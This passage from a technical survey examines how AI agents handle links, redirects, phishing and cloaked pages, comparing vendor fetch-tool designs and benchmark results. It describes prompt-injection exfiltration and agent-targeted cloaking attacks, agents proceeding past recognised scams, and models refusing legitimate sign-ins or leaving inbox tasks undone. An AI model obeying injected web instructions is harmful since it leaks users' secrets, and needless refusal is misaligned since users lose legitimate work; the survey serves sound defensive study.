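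Rehberger had pointed out this weakness in OpenAI's design, but Anthropic's rule made it easier to exploit. A page could generate new addresses as the agent worked, whereas OpenAI's design limits the attacker to addresses that the crawler has already recorded.

Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally, and did not pay a reward. It then stopped the tool from opening links in pages the tool had fetched. According to Willison, after this change Claude can open exact addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned.

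The change fixes the vulnerability but makes it harder for Claude to move between pages. An agent often needs to get from an overview page to the page with the details, and the obvious way is to follow a link. Under the stricter rule, Claude has to find the second page through a search or ask the user for its address. Some pages, such as an unlisted download page, may not appear in any search results.

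The rule does not test whether a destination is safe. A short link that the user copied from a text message passes because the user supplied it, even if the user doesn't know where it leads. A search result passes even if the site has changed since the search engine last visited it. Anthropic's documentation warns that some risk of data leaks remains and suggests that concerned developers turn the tool off, limit its number of requests, or restrict it to domains they know to be safe.

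Capping the number of requests would also limit how much an agent could leak through its choice of links, since each request can convey only a limited amount of information. The tool has no cap unless the developer sets one. It rejects addresses longer than 250 characters, which may occasionally block a legitimate link that contains another address.

Anthropic's page on the tool does not mention redirects, so a developer can't tell from it whether the domain restriction applies only to the claimed address or also to any hosts it redirects to.

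### What Claude Code does at a redirect

Claude Code has its own fetch tool, WebFetch, and its documentation covers redirects. The first detailed description came from outside Anthropic, in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (Shilkov, 2025). Shilkov watched the program run and found that it followed redirects within the same host but, when a redirect led to another host, returned it to the model.

A 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Tools reference*, covering version 2.1.239 of the program, confirms that the text WebFetch returns contains both the original address and the new one.

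Shilkov's observations and Anthropic's documentation together give the following sequence:

1. Claude gives the tool an address and a question about the page.
2. The tool changes `http` to `https` and removes any user name or password from the address. This also removes a misleading name before an "@" sign.
3. The tool sends the host name to Anthropic, which compares it with a blocklist.
4. The program applies the user's permission rules, and may ask the user or have a separate model review the request.
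5. The tool makes the request. If the server redirects to another page on the same host, the tool follows.
6. If the server redirects to another host, the tool stops and gives Claude the new address. A further call starts again at the first step.

Each new host requires a new call, so the new host is also checked against the blocklist and the permission rules. This deals with the failure Tenable found in ChatGPT. A link on an approved search engine could still forward to an unknown site, but approval of the search engine would not extend to that site.

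The blocklist offers modest protection. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the tool sends only the host name, and the program keeps each result for five minutes. Anthropic does not receive the rest of the address through this check, which is good for privacy. But a blocklist can't include a phishing site that nobody has reported, and a host check can't single out one harmful page on a site with millions of harmless ones. Users can also turn the check off.

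Shilkov writes that after the tool returns a redirect, Claude makes another call "if it trusts the new host". Anthropic's documentation mentions only that Claude then fetches the new address, and gives no criteria for the decision. Claude can compare the two hosts with the user's request and the text around the link, which it couldn't do if the tool followed redirects silently. Neither source measures how often Claude declines to follow a redirect.

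How much the user decides depends on the program's settings. In Manual mode, WebFetch prompts the user before it opens a page, except on domains the user has already allowed or blocked and on the built-in documentation sites. The user can approve a single request or all future requests to that domain. A redirect to an unfamiliar host therefore triggers another prompt.

Many users will never see that question. According to the later documentation for version 2.1.319, sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode. Anthropic says that in this mode a classifier reviews each fetch and can block it, and the user sees a prompt only for domains that a rule singles out. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying that the risks of prompt injection and data leaks in auto mode are "far lower than the average human reviewer".

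When the chain ends at a page, Claude usually doesn't see the page. A smaller model reads it and answers Claude's question. Anthropic warns that the answer can leave out anything Claude didn't ask about. If Claude asks only for the installation steps, it may get accurate steps without learning that the page is presented as belonging to a different company from the one that owns the host. To find that out, Claude would have to think to ask a second question about who publishes the page.

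Shilkov guesses that Anthropic uses this arrangement partly because an injected instruction must first get past the smaller model and then influence Claude through a summary in different words. Shilkov adds that the protection is not bulletproof.

These checks apply to WebFetch, but Claude Code can reach the web in other ways. Anthropic notes that if the user lets Claude run commands outside a sandbox (a restricted environment for programs), Claude can open any address with curl or a similar program. A user who wants to control every connection therefore has to restrict those commands too.

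Claude Code also checks the network address behind the host name when it opens a WebSocket, a less common type of connection that stays open so that a server can keep sending messages. It refuses to connect if the host name leads to a machine on a private network or to the internal service that gives a cloud computer its settings. This check may not work behind a proxy, which makes connections on the program's behalf, because Claude Code does not examine the address that the proxy finds.

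### The forum link under each design

The designs give different results for the forum's "Installation guide" link, which forwards through `short.example` to a download page at `files.example.net`. The table below assumes that the agent found the link by fetching the forum post and that the user has approved `forum.example.com` but neither of the other hosts. The first two rows show the two ways to apply a domain list, and the others follow the published descriptions.

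None of the designs checks the file behind the download button, so "proceeds" means only that the agent may make the request. The table also assumes ordinary HTTP redirects.

| Design | The forum's link | The short link | The download page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain list, first host only | Proceeds | Proceeds without a check | Proceeds without a check |
| Domain list, every hop | Proceeds | Stops, because `short.example` is not on the list | Not reached |
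| OpenAI's index of public addresses | Proceeds if the crawler has recorded this exact address. If not, tries another site or asks the user. | OpenAI's post does not specify a new check | OpenAI's post does not specify a new check |
| Anthropic's web fetch tool, before the July 2026 change | Proceeds, because the link appeared in a fetched page | Anthropic's page on the tool does not specify | Anthropic's page on the tool does not specify |
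| Claude's chat product, after the July 2026 change | Stops, unless the user entered the address or a search returned it | Not reached by this route | Not reached by this route |
| Claude Code in Manual mode | Proceeds to the redirect, then returns the new address to Claude | Asks the user if Claude makes a new call, then returns the next address | Asks the user if Claude makes a new call, then reads the page |
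| Claude Code in auto mode | Proceeds to the redirect unless the classifier blocks the request | Proceeds if Claude makes a new call and the classifier allows it | Proceeds if Claude makes a new call and the classifier allows it |

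## Does following a link to its end and inspecting it catch harmful destinations?

An agent that followed the forum's link to `files.example.net` could examine both the redirect chain, which shows how many hops the request took and which hosts it passed through, and the final page's address, text and appearance. More than a decade ago, researchers built detectors based on redirect chains to protect people browsing the web. Most tests from 2025 and 2026 instead measure whether a language model can recognise a harmful address or page.

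### What a redirect chain can reveal

*Shady Paths* (Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna, 2013) describes SpiderWeb, a detector that ignored the content of the final page and considered only how visitors had reached it. An antivirus company gave the researchers 388,098 redirect chains that its customers' browsers had followed in February and March 2012. The customers were in 145 countries, and the chains led to 34,011 addresses. SpiderWeb processed them in four steps:

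1. It merged all the chains that ended at the same page, or at pages with similar addresses, into one graph.
2. It discarded graphs with fewer than four different chains, as well as graphs that included very popular sites.
3. It calculated 28 features of each remaining graph. These included the range of countries and browsers among the visitors, and whether most chains passed through a single hub.
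4. A classifier, which the researchers had trained on labelled examples, marked each graph as malicious or harmless.

The features reflected how criminals worked at the time. Many attacks exploited a flaw in a particular version of a browser or plugin. Attackers sent vulnerable visitors to the harmful page and everyone else elsewhere, so the people who reached the harmful page had unusually similar software. Malicious chains also tended to cross several domains, while harmless ones often included a step within one site, such as a login page.

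In the main test, SpiderWeb caught 83% of the malicious graphs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Only 25 of the 196 graphs were malicious, so a few more misses would have noticeably lowered the 83%. When the researchers required six chains per graph, SpiderWeb made no errors, but only three malicious graphs remained in the test.

The researchers then ran SpiderWeb on the whole data set, and it flagged 3,368 addresses. The antivirus company had missed 778 of these, though the researchers could not confirm that 51 of the 778 were harmful. SpiderWeb missed 497 addresses that the company had caught, which the researchers attribute to having too few chains for those addresses.

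An agent that opens a link sees only one chain, so it could not use most of this method. When Stringhini and colleagues removed the features that describe the graph as a whole, detection fell from 83% to 33%, and then to 15% when they also removed the features that describe the visitors. A company that runs agents for many users could pool their chains, but its agents would probably run the same software from a few data centres, so they would lack the variety that SpiderWeb relied on. Even when visitors are varied, the earliest ones have no protection. In a simulation of 10,914 visits to pages that SpiderWeb eventually recognised, 723 came before it had enough chains to block the page.

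A long redirect chain was a poor warning sign. Stringhini and colleagues ranked a short chain as the eighth most important sign of a malicious page and a long chain as the ninth most important sign of a harmless one. Two earlier detectors, SURF and WarningBird, had treated long chains as suspicious. When Stringhini and colleagues built classifiers from only those systems' redirect features, the classifiers missed 81% and 62% of the malicious graphs, respectively. The comparison put both systems at a disadvantage because it left out the search results and Twitter data that their designers had combined with the chains.

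These results describe the web of 2012, but Garg and colleagues later found long chains that were harmless, which also gives little reason to judge a link by its number of hops. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that looks for traits shared by many phishing links, such as patterns in domain names, network addresses and security certificate issuers. Its designers had found that automated services often fail to retrieve the phishing page.

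### Facebook's check at the moment of the click

The largest measurement of link checking in use comes from Facebook. Facebook rewrites links to other sites much as the email security services do, and Li's *Shim Shimmeny* (2020) describes how its server handled a click:

1. If Facebook's classifiers or staff had marked the destination as malicious with high confidence, the server blocked it.
2. If the evidence was weaker, the server showed a warning, and the visitor could choose to continue.
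3. If nothing was wrong with the destination, the server checked a one-time code in the link, which tied it to the browser for which Facebook had generated it. This kept outsiders from using the server as an open redirect.
4. If the code was missing or did not match, the visitor saw a notice about leaving Facebook and could again continue. Otherwise the server forwarded the visitor immediately.

Li, then a visiting researcher at the company, analysed a month of clicks from August and September 2019. In the last column below, repeated encounters with the same warning count as one.

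| What the visitor saw | Times | Share of visitors who continued |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 6.2 billion | – |
| Notice about leaving Facebook | 299.4 million | 23.0% |
| Block | 28.6 million | Not possible |
| Warning about a suspicious link | 288,000 | 18.2% |

More than 90% of the 328 million warnings were notices that the user was leaving Facebook. The server blocked the destination or flagged it as suspicious in only about 0.4% of clicks.

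People heeded Facebook's warnings about suspicious links roughly four times in five, about as often as they heed warnings from Chrome and Firefox. Expert labellers examined 100 suspicious addresses that someone had visited despite the warning and judged 36 malicious and 15 harmless. The other 49 were no longer available. Among 100 addresses that nobody had visited after the warning, 42 were malicious and 6 were harmless. People had a slight ability to tell malicious addresses from harmless ones, but not enough for Facebook to treat a click on "continue" as evidence of a false alarm.

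The labellers examined only addresses that had triggered a warning or notice, so the study does not show how many harmful destinations the check missed. The notices about leaving Facebook provide some evidence, because they appeared only for destinations that had passed the check. The labellers found that 14 of 200 sampled destinations from these notices were malicious. The rate for ordinary links was probably lower, since attackers have a reason to spread Facebook links that forward elsewhere.

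Li also considered whether browsers could do the same job without the delay of an extra hop. Modern browsers could already hide the address of the page a visitor came from, although nearly 45 million browsers in the data were too old to do so. Browsers' warnings about dangerous sites were a weaker substitute. Chrome, Firefox and Safari rely on Google's Safe Browsing list, and only 9 of the 200 suspicious addresses had ever appeared on it. According to research cited by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *ScamWorld*, the list still flags fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days.

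Facebook covered more sites partly because it could use its own records of accounts, friendships and user behaviour. An agent that inspects an unfamiliar page has no such records and has to rely on a blocklist or the model's own judgement.

### Can a model judge an address?

An agent can judge an address before sending any request, which is an advantage over following the link. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Beta, on 10,000 addresses, half of them phishing. The models classified 88% to 89% correctly. With six labelled examples, they reached 90% to 94%.

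The results look much worse when phishing is rare. The researchers also tested samples of 1,000 addresses that contained only ten phishing links. In one sample, the published rates imply that GPT-4o caught eight of the ten but raised 81 false alarms, while Grok caught nine and raised 35. An agent that relied on GPT-4o would have stopped at about ten harmless links for every phishing link it avoided, and phishing is probably rarer than one in a hundred among the links most agents encounter.

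Recognising a bad address may also be harder in the middle of a task. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents account details for fictional services and asked them to sign in at a particular address. In the phishing cases, the address or connection was wrong in one of eight ways, such as a misspelled domain, a different ending or a bare numeric address, but the page usually looked the same as the real one. Across the seven models tested, the share of phishing runs in which the agent submitted account details ranged from 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama 3.1 8B).

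Two features of the test make these rates hard to interpret. One of the eight kinds of phishing case used the correct host over an unencrypted connection, and every model leaked in more than 80% of those cases. Sending a password that way is dangerous, but the agent has not mistaken one host for another. Without those cases, Sonnet's leak rate drops to about 10%. The services were also fictional, so a model could not know their real domains from its training, and in half of the runs it was not told what they were.

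In another test, the researchers gave the model the official domain and told it to compare that with the page's domain. The refusal columns below show how often an agent failed to sign in at a legitimate page.

| Model | Leaks, no help | Leaks, official domain given | Refusals, no help | Refusals, official domain given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
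| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 71.9% | 5.2% | 15.6% |

Leaks fell for all seven models, and refusals fell for five of them. The two Claude models still leaked in about 12% of the phishing runs, but that is close to the one-eighth of those runs that used unencrypted connections, so both models probably rejected nearly every wrong host. A tool that compared the address with the official domain worked about as well for the Claude models and better for Gemini and Qwen.

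A model that has the correct address only has to compare two names, which is easier than deciding whether a name looks suspicious. The method suits banks and employers, whose domains a user can record in advance. It would not help with the download page at `files.example.net` unless someone had already given the agent the address where the program's makers publish their files.

Ahmed and colleagues also had agents sort an inbox without asking them to sign in anywhere. Both Claude models leaked in only 1.8% of phishing runs, but mostly because they did so little. Opus left 88% of the legitimate requests undone and Sonnet 64%. In a further test, agents received a phishing link for a real task and could find the trusted site in their records. Even the best model, GPT-5-mini, reached that site safely only 27.7% of the time.

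### Can a model judge a page?

Models have more evidence once they see the page. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) gave models the address, HTML and a screenshot of each of 19,131 phishing sites. GPT-4.1 recognised 93.9% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 90.5%. Two older detectors, which compare pages with a reference list of known brands, recognised between 28% and 43%.

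The older detectors wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the 243 harmless sites in the test, compared with 2.9% for GPT-4.1 and 6.2% for Gemini. GPT-4.1 was undecided about another 22%, so an agent that asked its user about every undecided case would interrupt often.

Extra information did not always help models name the brand that a page imitated. They did best with screenshots, and text from the address or HTML sometimes misled them. In the *CLASP* (2025) system, however, the component that read HTML raised the most reliable alarms, with 97% correct, compared with 84% for the component that saw only the address. But the HTML component missed many phishing sites, while the address-only component caught 72%.

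Sometimes a page looks harmless but its address suggests phishing. *PhishDebate* (2025) describes four model-based agents examining what appeared to be an ordinary error page. Two found nothing wrong with the text or the HTML. The other two noticed that the path contained "wells" twice, which suggested an imitation of the bank Wells Fargo, and after a second round all four agreed that it was phishing. Other addresses show few warning signs, as with the shopping and promotional pages on large hosting platforms that human annotators disagreed about most in the collection behind *MemoPhishAgent* (2026).

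Fetching a page once may not be enough to find the harmful part. *TraceScope* (2026) reports that phishing sites often hide it behind several harmless-looking steps, such as a puzzle, and that ordinary crawlers never get past them. TraceScope therefore uses an agent that clicks through the site. This can reveal more, but it goes beyond inspection because the clicks may have effects.

The tests so far mostly asked models for a verdict, while *ScamWorld* compares verdicts with behaviour. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 scam sites, from fake shops to investment schemes, and sent agents to them with ordinary requests such as making a purchase or a booking. Agents based on six models completed the harmful step in 11% to 35% of cases. When the researchers asked whether a site was a scam, the same agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them earlier.

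So the agents probably recognized the danger in most of these failures. In 45% of the runs in which a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Agents most often justified this by pointing to the user's request. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private individual and then paid it. Adding a sentence to the request warning that some sites may be scams cut the scam success rate by 24 percentage points and the task completion rate on legitimate sites by 3 points.

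The address played almost no part in these decisions. Hiding it raised the deception rate by only 2 points, and just 3.2% of the agents' warnings relied on the address alone. This helps explain why GPT-5.6 Luna fell for only 11% of the scam sites here but, in *CredLeakBench*, submitted account details in half of the phishing runs in which a user had asked it to sign in. The scam sites always showed a warning sign in their content before the final step, and the researchers had added that sign to about half of the sites. The false sign-in pages in *CredLeakBench* usually differed from the real ones only in their address.

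High detection rates on known attacks can also give false confidence. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) found that six email agents caught every phishing message from older public collections, but several missed most of the messages that the researchers had tailored to them. Attackers can likewise test their pages on the agents they hope to deceive.

### When the inspected page contains instructions

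Inspecting a page also exposes the model to prompt injection. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether a page could make an agent leak data while answering a user's request for a summary. The page contained instructions to send a secret, such as an access key, to the attacker's server.

The researchers put the instructions in four different parts of the page, including its title and its hidden description. They compared direct links with redirects, and requests to send the whole secret at once with requests to send it in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, for 480 runs in total. Data reached the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%), but never in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the model's written answer showed no sign of the leak, so a check on that answer would have missed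 it. Data leaked about as often with redirects (89% of runs) as with direct links (88%).

The team then tested defences on a single version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which data leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Standing instruction to treat web text as data | 66.7% |
| Markers around text from the web | 100% |
| Both the instruction and the markers | 56.7% |
| Allow-list of domains for outgoing requests | 0% |
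| "Redirect detection" | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" in the address | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings in the address | 0% |
| All of the above | 0% |

The first three defences depend on the model following its instructions, and the agent still leaked in more than half of the runs. The allow-list works outside the model, but it scored perfectly because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list. An open redirect on an approved site could still bypass it, as Bing's links bypassed ChatGPT's check.

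The result for "redirect detection" is even less informative. The abstract credits "redirect-chain analysis", but the defence never followed a redirect chain. It blocked bare numeric addresses, certain domain endings and paths containing words such as "collect", which appears in the paper's sample attack addresses. The runs in this comparison also involved no redirects. *Silent Egress* therefore provides no evidence on whether following a redirect chain protects an agent.

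The agent tried to send data in only 23% of runs with the word filter and in none with the filter for random-looking strings. This is puzzling because a filter that acts after the model has made its request should not change how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings when that filter was active, but they do not explain how it could have detected the filter.

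The researchers chose conditions that favoured the attacker. They placed the secret directly in the model's input, gave the model few other instructions and ran everything on local machines. They argue that larger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they tested only one model, so the 88% cannot serve as an estimate for commercial agents. They also propose keeping web text separate so that it cannot directly trigger a request to another server. An agent built this way could use a model without access to the user's data to examine an unfamiliar page, but the researchers did not build or test such an agent.

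## How does cloaking mislead an inspection, and how is it detected?

Even at the right address, a server that uses cloaking can send one page to the visitor who inspects and another to the visitor who acts. A detector can judge only the page it receives, and the server may never send that page to anyone else.

Cloaking can mislead an agent in two opposite ways. A phishing site may treat the agent as a security scanner and show it a harmless page. The agent then tells its user that the link is fine, and the user opens it to find an imitation sign-in page. Or a site may show the harmful version only to agents, so a user who checks the link sees nothing wrong. An agent can also cause the mismatch itself by inspecting a page with a fetch tool in a data centre and then signing in through the user's browser. The requests appear to come from two unrelated visitors, so the site may serve them different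 pages, and the agent has inspected only the first.

### From search spam to phishing

Cloaking began as a way to cheat search engines. Spammers gave their crawlers a page full of popular search terms, while people who clicked the search result got a different page, such as a shop selling counterfeit goods.

Some pages cloaked with redirects, showing false content to crawlers and using a script to send browsers elsewhere. Chellapilla and Maykov studied these pages in *A Taxonomy of JavaScript Redirection Spam*, a 2007 paper from Microsoft. Many crawlers did not run scripts, so they never left the first page. The researchers loaded each page with JavaScript off and again with it on, then compared the final addresses. Excluding redirects within one host and other routine cases, they counted 2,712 suspicious pages among 782,937 popular search results (0.35%) and 7,196 among 934,876 blogs with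 lucrative search terms in their names (0.77%). Both counts are approximate because the researchers treated every remaining script redirect as spam.

Spammers also began to hide their pages from the people and programs looking for spam. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) describes sites that showed harmless content to anyone who opened the address directly instead of clicking on a search result. One address could therefore have three versions, one each for the crawler, the searcher and the investigator. An agent that opens an address from an email or a list also opens it directly, so it could be shown the same harmless version as the investigator.

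Phishing sites usually reach people through messages, so they have little use for a good search ranking. Instead, they use cloaking to stay off the blocklists that browsers rely on, by showing security scanners a harmless page or an error. The survey *From Past to Present* (2025) concludes that existing anti-phishing systems remain vulnerable to cloaking.

### Signals that separate one visitor from another

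Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, list four classes of signal that a site can use:

- The declared name, which is the User-Agent string and the other information that a visitor's software sends with it.
- The network address, which can show whether a request comes from a home connection, a data centre or a range that an AI company has published.
- The behaviour of the software, such as whether it runs JavaScript and how it sets up an encrypted connection.
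- Conduct over time, such as the order and pace of a visitor's actions.

Commercial services that protect websites from unwanted bots evaluate all four, so a site that uses them isn't necessarily hiding anything. An agent can easily change its declared name, but it will still connect from the same data centre and run the same software.

About a decade ago, Invernizzi, Thomas and other Google researchers obtained ten cloaking packages from underground forums, at prices from $167 to $13,188, and described them in *Cloak of Visibility*. The six most sophisticated all checked the visitor's declared name, network address and previous page. None came close to using every identification method in the research literature, and the researchers saw no reason for sellers to add more while the simple checks worked.

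One cloaking package came with a list of 51.7 million network addresses to hide the real content from. The list covered 30 security companies, as well as universities, hosting companies and public clouds. An agent running in a public cloud could have an address on such a list even if whoever compiled the list had never thought about AI agents.

### Comparing what different visitors receive

The main way to detect cloaking is to request the same address as two or more visitors and compare the results. The comparison is difficult because many pages differ on every visit even without cloaking, as advertisements rotate, headlines change and servers print the time.

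Chen and colleagues fetched pages repeatedly with the same browser over a minute or two, and a plain comparison of the text flagged 7.2% of sites for apparent cloaking, although nothing about the visitor had changed. When they made the requests under the names of AI agents, the comparison flagged 7.7% to 8.9%, so most of that apparent cloaking could have been ordinary variation in the pages.

Their solution is to measure the ordinary variation and subtract it. They break the main text of each copy into overlapping runs of five words. If A and B are the sets of runs in two copies, the difference between them is

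δ(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. With two browser copies, r₁ and r₂, and an agent's copy, a, the unexplained difference is

Δ = min[δ(r₁, a), δ(r₂, a)] − δ(r₁, r₂)

Suppose the two browser copies differ by 0.10 and the agent's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12. The unexplained difference is 0.02, which is below the 0.05 threshold the researchers used in their main test, so the method would not flag the page. If the agent's copy differed by 0.60, the unexplained difference would be 0.50 and the method would flag the page.

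A single added sentence barely changes this score on a long page, even if the sentence is an instruction to the agent. The researchers therefore also count the words in sentences that appear in neither browser copy. Together, the two measures found 97% of the changes the researchers planted in test pages and flagged only 0.9% of sites when the "other visitor" was the same browser again. Because the method compares text, it misses changes that affect only an image.

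A site may show different visitors different content without trying to deceive anyone. A news site can send phones a shorter page than desktop computers, and a shop can show prices in the visitor's currency. In 2006, Wu and Davison's *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* separated such cases from deception in two steps. A filter first picked out pages whose crawler and browser copies differed suspiciously, and a classifier then predicted which of these pages used a difference in meaning to deceive a search engine.

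### Google's 2016 study

Invernizzi and colleagues used comparison on a much larger scale and tried to recognise many kinds of cloaking at once:

1. They assembled 94,946 labelled addresses. Of these, 75,079 came from a list of the million most popular websites, and the team assumed they were harmless. The other 19,867 were counterfeit luxury shops from an earlier study of cloaking.
2. They visited every address with 11 visitor profiles, three times each, for a total of over 3.5 million fetches. The profiles combined desktop Chrome, Chrome on Android or a simple fetch tool with different declared names and networks. Some profiles arrived from a Google search page, and some clicked on the page after it loaded.
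3. They compared the copies from every pair of profiles, looking at text, page structure, images, screenshots, topics and network requests.
4. They compared the three copies from each profile with one another to measure ordinary variation. The classifier received the differences between profiles both as they were and divided by this variation.
5. They trained the classifier on nine tenths of the addresses and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every address.

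The classifier labelled 95.5% of the addresses correctly. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the harmless sites and missed 18% of the counterfeit shops.

About one in five addresses in this sample was a counterfeit shop. If only 100 of 10,000 addresses cloaked, the same error rates would result in 82 correct detections and 89 false alarms.

Some of the apparent errors came from wrong labels, since many of the shops did not cloak and a few popular sites carried advertisements that did. Other false alarms occurred because a site had changed between visits or because Cloudflare's "checking your browser" page had blocked some visits. Many of the missed shops returned errors at random, so copies from one profile differed as much as copies from different profiles.

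The most informative single feature was a JavaScript redirect to another domain. It appeared at 41.8% of the cloaking addresses and 0.62% of the others, which makes it much stronger evidence than an ordinary redirect. More than half of the cloaking addresses did not use one, so the classifier also needed the comparisons. Comparing page structure caught more cloaking than any other single comparison, but leaving it out did the least harm because other comparisons found the same pages. Leaving out screenshots caused the most misses.

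The team then ran the classifier on 135,577 unlabelled addresses from searches and advertisements for products that scammers favour. It found cloaking against Google's crawler in 11.7% of the search results for luxury goods and 4.9% of the advertisements for weight-loss products and mobile apps. The sites relied on different checks:

| What the site checked | Cloaked search results | Cloaked advertisements |
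|---|---|---|
| Whether the visitor runs JavaScript | 22.4% | 49.6% |
| Whether the visitor has Google's declared name or network address | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Whether the visitor has clicked on something | 10.6% | 18.0% |
| Whether the visitor arrived from another page | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Whether the visitor uses a phone | 4.9% | 8.5% |

No single profile could pass all of these checks. A desktop browser that runs scripts would pass the first check, but a site that targets phones would still hide its real page from it. The site macauwinner.tk looked like an unused domain to visitors outside the United States. To visitors on American home and mobile connections, it showed advertisements and fake warnings that named their internet provider.

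The researchers could drop a few profiles with little loss. A reduced set used a mobile browser, a desktop browser and Google's crawler, all on Google's or cloud networks. It still raised few false alarms but missed about twice as many cloaked pages as the full system.

Checking where a link resolves would often have missed the cloaking. In 60.6% of the cloaked advertisements and 22.0% of the cloaked search results, the site changed the page without sending the visitor to another address. In these cases, the claimed address, the redirect chain and the resolved address could all be the same for the scanner as for the victim.

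Repeating a visit can also spoil the comparison. Two of the packages the team obtained could show a visitor the real page once and then only the harmless version for the next 24 hours. If an agent fetched such a page twice from one network address, it would see a difference caused by its earlier visit rather than by the name it gave the second time.

### Phishing sites that hide from scanners

Some cloaking happens in the visitor's browser. The server sends everyone the same file, and a script in it determines whether the phishing page appears. *CrawlPhish* (Zhang, Oest and colleagues, 2021) sorts these scripts into three groups. Some wait for an action such as a click, some check the browser's characteristics, and some look for signs of a bot, such as how long the page stays open.

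A script of this kind can hide the phishing page from a scanner, but the scanner still receives the script. CrawlPhish therefore ran every branch of each script, regardless of the conditions that normally select one, and compared what appeared on the screen. It needed about 30 seconds per site, wrongly reported cloaking in 1.45% of cases and missed it in 1.75%.

The researchers applied the method to 112,005 phishing sites from 2018 and 2019 and found cloaking scripts on 35,067 of them (31.3%). The share grew from 23.32% to 33.70% over the 14-month study. They also built 150 phishing sites, without collecting anyone's data, and found that scripts from each of the three groups could get past the warnings in Chrome, Edge and other major browsers. In a separate user study, the scripts generally did not discourage people from visiting.

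Outsiders usually can't see the code that runs on a phishing site's server, but researchers can sometimes obtain it from phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for setting up such sites. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 kits from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 600 (46%) blocked visitors by network address and 312 (24%) blocked particular internet providers, while 284 (22%) made no attempt to evade detection. Much of the code was reused, with 126 kits containing nearly identical blocklists.

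Defenders can exploit this reuse. *Characterizing Phishing Pages by JavaScript Capabilities* (2025) describes a system that groups phishing pages, with 97% accuracy, by the kit used to build them, so an analyst who has worked out how one page is cloaked could apply the result to others from the same kit.

*PhishParrot* (Nakano, Koide and Chiba, 2025) cites an earlier study that found cloaking in 96.5% of 2,933 phishing kits, well above the rate that Ousat and colleagues' figures suggest. The earlier team and Ousat's collected different kits. Neither figure is the share of live phishing pages that cloak, because one kit may produce a single page and another thousands.

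PhishParrot tries to get past cloaking by posing as the kind of visitor the site targets. It makes a simple first visit, finds similar past cases and uses a language model to infer which browser, country and type of network the attackers probably want. Then it visits again with that profile. Nakano and colleagues tested it with three phishing detectors on 32,487 suspicious addresses in March 2025. When an automated browser in a US data centre fetched the pages, the detectors classified 51% to 59% of the addresses correctly. With PhishParrot's profiles, they classified 85% to 93% correctly.

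Imitating ordinary users at random helped little. With random combinations of browser, country and network, the detectors were right only 52% to 64% of the time. Over half of the profiles PhishParrot chose used a home connection in Japan, which reflects the campaigns in that month's sample.

But cloaking can't explain the whole improvement. The most accurate of the three detectors went from catching 62% of phishing sites to catching 95%, which cloaking could explain, since a detector should miss a phishing page that a site hides from it. Its false alarms on other sites also fell, from 48% to 10%, even though those sites had no phishing page to hide.

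### Demonstrations against AI agents

In 2025, two security companies showed that the same technique works against agents. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a test at the software company JFrog, on an internal website with instructions for programmers. People who opened the page saw the instructions, but when the server detected an agent, it returned a page that told the agent to identify itself with a secret key stored on the user's computer.

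Zychlinski tried this on Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in agent, and the attack succeeded with all three models tested: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper gives no number of runs and did not test the same request on an uncloaked page, so cloaking is unlikely to have made the request more persuasive. Cloaking adds concealment, because a user or scanner that opened the address later would find only the instructions.

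SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) reports two tests with invented people. In the first, the website of a designer named Zerphina Quortane served ordinary browsers a flattering portfolio and AI tools a profile that called the designer a "Notorious Product Saboteur". OpenAI's browser, Atlas, and other AI tools repeated the negative account. SPLX criticises ChatGPT and Perplexity for not flagging the inconsistency, but each had received only one version of the page and had nothing to compare it with.

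In the second test, Atlas ranked five fictional job applicants from their online résumés. One applicant's page showed AI tools an inflated version, and Atlas ranked that applicant first, with 88 points out of 100. When SPLX gave the model the résumés that people would see, the same applicant came last with 26 points, and the other four scores did not change. An employer who opened the cloaked link to check would see only the modest version, whereas they could read a lie on an ordinary public résumé.

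SPLX researchers Ivan Vlahov and Bastien Eymery, quoted in The Hacker News, said that one such rule on a server "can shape what millions of users see as authoritative output". SPLX ran its tests on a handful of pages that it controlled. Like the JFrog test, these tests show that a site owner can deceive these products, but they don't measure how often this happens. Chen and colleagues later found that text meant only for agents was rare on popular sites.

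Cloaking against agents is also harder for its victims to notice than the older kinds:

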